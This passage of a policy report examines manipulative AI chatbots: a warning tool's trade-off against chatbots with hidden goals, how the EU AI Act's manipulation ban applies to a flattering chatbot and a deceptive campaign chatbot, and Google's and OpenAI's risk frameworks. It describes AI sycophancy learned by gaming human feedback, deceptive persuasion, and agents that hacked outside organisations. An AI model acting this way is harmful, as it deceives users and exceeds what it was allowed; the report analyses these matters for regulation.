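The warden does more harm than good if fewer than about one in five conversations involve a chatbot with a hidden goal. If 5 in every 100 did, the warden would prevent about 2 bad decisions and cause about 8. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and some of the decisions behind the 8.6 points were not really mistakes. For example, when the warden made people wary of giving an honest coding assistant access to a folder, they usually offered it the specific files instead. The estimate also comes from only 120 people.

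The evidence on general trust is more reassuring. Orchinik and Rand's warning lowered trust in generative AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. In the DISARM experiment, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups once everyone had learned that the chatbot was manipulative. People who had seen the disclosures showed a larger drop only in the belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart. But neither study included a chatbot that gave honest advice, and people can keep their general trust in AI while dismissing a particular answer.

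The balance between useful warnings and false alarms should improve if people use wardens where hidden goals are likely. A shop or broker has an obvious reason to make its chatbot steer customers, so a warden's warnings could be worth some false alarms there. If an assistant has nothing to sell, the same warnings would mostly interrupt good advice.

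## Rules on manipulative AI: EU law and company thresholds

The remedies tested so far are voluntary. A developer can leave out a truthful prompt, and a shop has little reason to offer customers a warden against its own chatbot. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some manipulation and requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of it. Google and OpenAI also have their own rules for severe risks, and in 2025 they changed how those rules treat persuasion, in opposite directions.

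### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

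The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each element. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wants a narrow reading because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

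Subliminal techniques, such as flashing words on a screen too briefly to notice, work outside conscious awareness. Written chat offers little scope for that, but the Commission's examples also include misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. A chatbot that presents only the facts supporting one side might conceivably qualify.

Manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. No human has to intend this. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It adds that a system may also learn them by gaming human feedback.

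The EU AI Act's preamble extends the ban on manipulation to influence that people notice but cannot resist, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at manipulation that people do not notice. Including noticeable influence brings the EU closer to Klenk's view than to that of Susser and colleagues, but the Commission still describes manipulation as covert "in most cases".

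Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The ban may not cover a model that merely hallucinates, or makes things up by accident. It is least likely to apply if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive fields such as health, education or elections.

The Commission borrows from consumer law to judge whether a technique impairs decisions. An authority asks how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets, or a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. The authority must show that the system is capable of changing behaviour, but need not prove that it has done so. The impairment must be substantial, but it can affect how people form opinions as well as what they do. The Commission also notes that, under EU consumer case law,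 accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, which is relevant to paltering.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on how severe, widespread and lasting it is, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. The Commission also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

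### Two chatbots tested against the elements

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has learned from users' ratings to take their side. A user describes a quarrel with their sister, and the chatbot tells them they were right to cut her off.

Suppose also that a political party offers voters a chatbot with instructions to persuade them using facts. In one conversation it makes 22 claims, about 7 of them false, which is roughly what happened in the most persuasive British conversations. No authority has ruled on cases like these, but the guidelines suggest the following results:

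| Element | Flattering chatbot | Campaign chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable | Probably met |
| Substantially impaired ability to decide | Doubtful | Plausible |
| Decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Possible for some users | Possible for some voters |
| Significant harm | Probably not met | Doubtful |

The flattery resembles the Commission's example of a system that games human feedback. The company could reply that the behaviour was incidental and it had taken precautions, but since the GPT-4o update, no developer can easily claim that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

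Evidence of impairment is weaker, because Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic models only with critical ones, and Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that sycophantic AI had no significant effect on people's certainty compared with neutral AI. Proving harm is the biggest obstacle, because a missed apology is unlikely to count as significant harm.

The result changes if the user says they feel better without their heart medication and the chatbot praises them for trusting their body. The Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could expect certain users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and did not take adequate precautions. A company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to act on almost any bad advice,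 so for the largest chatbots the result may depend mostly on whether the precautions were adequate.

The campaign chatbot's false claims are probably deceptive, and the allowance for hallucination is unlikely to help the party because elections are one of the sensitive fields. The 15 or so true claims are harder to classify. The Commission does not list making many claims as a technique, but it describes lawful persuasion as supporting people's ability to evaluate information. A voter who hears more claims than anyone could check might argue that the chatbot undermined that ability.

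The Commission also excludes minor influence. The small shifts in the American election study might therefore not count, but the larger ones among opponents in Canada and Poland are more likely to.

Even then, voting for a candidate on false grounds does not harm the voter physically, psychologically or financially. The Commission accepts that broader societal harm can compound the four main types of harm, but leaves unclear whether damage to an election would be enough by itself. The ban may therefore not cover the campaign chatbot, even if it is plainly deceptive. The ban would be more likely to apply if the chatbot told voters about a made-up tax on savings and they lost money by emptying their accounts.

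### A test of outcomes as well as process

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if there is outcome harm, or a real likelihood of it, as well as process harm. The Commission's clearest example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. For the same reason, the Act would not prohibit a chatbot from using guilt and a made-up statistic about the neighbours to get a parent to buy a carbon monoxide alarm.

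The health app that urged users to record their meals shows how narrow the prohibition is. Only its manipulative reply to a dangerously underweight user could meet every element. A plain reply might harm that user just as much, but it uses no prohibited technique.

There is a reasonable case for this restraint. People disagree about which emotional appeals are manipulative, and a ban on all of them, backed by fines of 7% of turnover, could deter companies from giving useful health warnings. But the harm requirement is difficult to apply because the same words can help one person and hurt another, which is why El-Sayed and colleagues concentrated on process.

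It also leaves out small harms to many people. The Commission considers scale when it assesses whether harm is significant, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". A chatbot that manipulated a million customers into wasting €5 each would cost them €5 million in total and might still not meet the threshold.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law, prohibits misleading and aggressive selling whether or not it causes significant harm, so it works better than the AI Act against a savings app whose chatbot lies about a fund. It applies only to commerce and would not cover a chatbot that lies on behalf of a political party. Separate EU rules on political advertising require disclosure and restrict the use of personal data for targeting.

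The newer KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, depends less on proof of harm. It would require providers of AI companions open to minors, and of many general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026). In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a dependency that may take a long time to develop.

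### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text, shows no change to Article 5(1)(a). The amendment added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In its 2 December announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission describes its draft guidance on these bans as a complement to the 2025 guidelines, so those still stand.

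The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office handles systems offered by the company that made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. The AI Office would therefore handle a case about flattery by ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually handle one about a political party's campaign chatbot built on another company's model.

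On the same day, a rule took effect requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Disclosure can keep people from mistaking an AI for a person, but the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that it will not make the AI's arguments less persuasive.

It is too early to know how well the ban works. When the Commission reviewed the list of prohibited practices in May 2026, most of the member states it consulted saw no need for changes but said they had almost no practical experience to judge by, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations as the first test of the Act's enforcement. No case under the manipulation ban appears to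 be public.

An authority that brings a case will need evidence of a causal link between the technique and the person's decision. Transcripts may not provide it, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds. The Commission allows authorities to rely on existing scientific knowledge, so randomised experiments could serve as evidence.

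### Manipulation as a systemic risk

Article 5 applies to a system that someone sells or uses. Another part of the Act applies earlier, to the most capable general-purpose models. Their makers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this duty into a procedure that companies can choose to sign up to. A company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the duty.

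According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of manipulation focuses on distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that flatters one user about a quarrel is far from meeting this definition, although the same flattery across hundreds of millions of users might meet it.

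For each risk, a signatory has to work through several steps:

1. Write scenarios of how the risk could arise in the real world, a requirement that ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, highlights in its analysis of the Code.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, add safeguards and assess the model again, until every risk is acceptable.

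A manipulation scenario might involve a government running thousands of chatbot accounts before a foreign election. The company would have to determine how much its model adds to what that government could already do, which calls for a control-group comparison like those used in persuasion research.

The Code leaves more to the company's judgement than Article 5 does, since the signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable. But it requires the company to assess the model without waiting for someone to be harmed. The Code also has legal backing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

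### Google's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to its own rules for severe risks. Version 3.1 of those rules, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated 17 April 2026. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no steps to reduce that risk.

A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory, describes research on the subject as "nascent", and says the level may change substantially.

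Before releasing a model that had reached the level, Google would have to argue in writing that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable. The framework also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because someone who stole them could remove its safeguards. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security to guard better against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google did not go further because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has some ways to defend itself.

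Google sets its threshold far above what an ordinary user would call manipulation. Its framework treats manipulation as misuse, where someone uses the model to do large-scale harm, so unintended sycophancy does not fit easily. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers biological and other weapons and models that might undermine human control, but it does not yet cover manipulation.

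Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation level. This is compatible with the model's success in the tests with 10,101 people, because changing how people invest £1 is not severe harm. But the framework doesn't define how large a change in belief counts as substantial, so outsiders cannot tell how far below that level Gemini was.

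### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI monitored persuasion before Google did. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, included persuasion from the first version in December 2023. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised version concentrated on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

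OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

Critics told *Fortune* that this was a mistake. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni said language models were becoming more persuasive and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, said persuasion can be extremely dangerous to particular groups, such as children and people who know little about AI.

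Later evidence gives some support to OpenAI's position on catastrophic risk. Most of the AI's effect in the British debate experiment had faded after ten months, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changed opinions on basic income. Neither effect looks sudden or impossible to remedy. However, saying that persuasion is hard to measure would be a poor argument for that position, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people.

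The substitutes also cover less than the original category. A ban on political campaigning does not protect someone who asks a model for advice about their marriage, and investigations of misuse begin after a model is in use. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update ten days after it published the new framework. Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have prevented that release, because OpenAI's persuasion tests measured how well models argued or talked others into something, not whether they flattered users.

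OpenAI and Google differ less in Europe. Both signed the Code of Practice in 2025, which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation regardless of what their own frameworks contain.

### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5(1)(a), but state attorneys general can sue companies that mislead consumers. These suits concern what a company told the public, so a state could show that a company misdescribed its chatbot without settling whether flattery is manipulation or whether the chatbot engaged the user's reasoning. Those questions would be hard to avoid under Article 5.

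However, a company might be able to meet such a claim by describing its chatbot more honestly, without making it less sycophantic. That might help users very little, since the warning labels that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested did not measurably change how right people felt they were.
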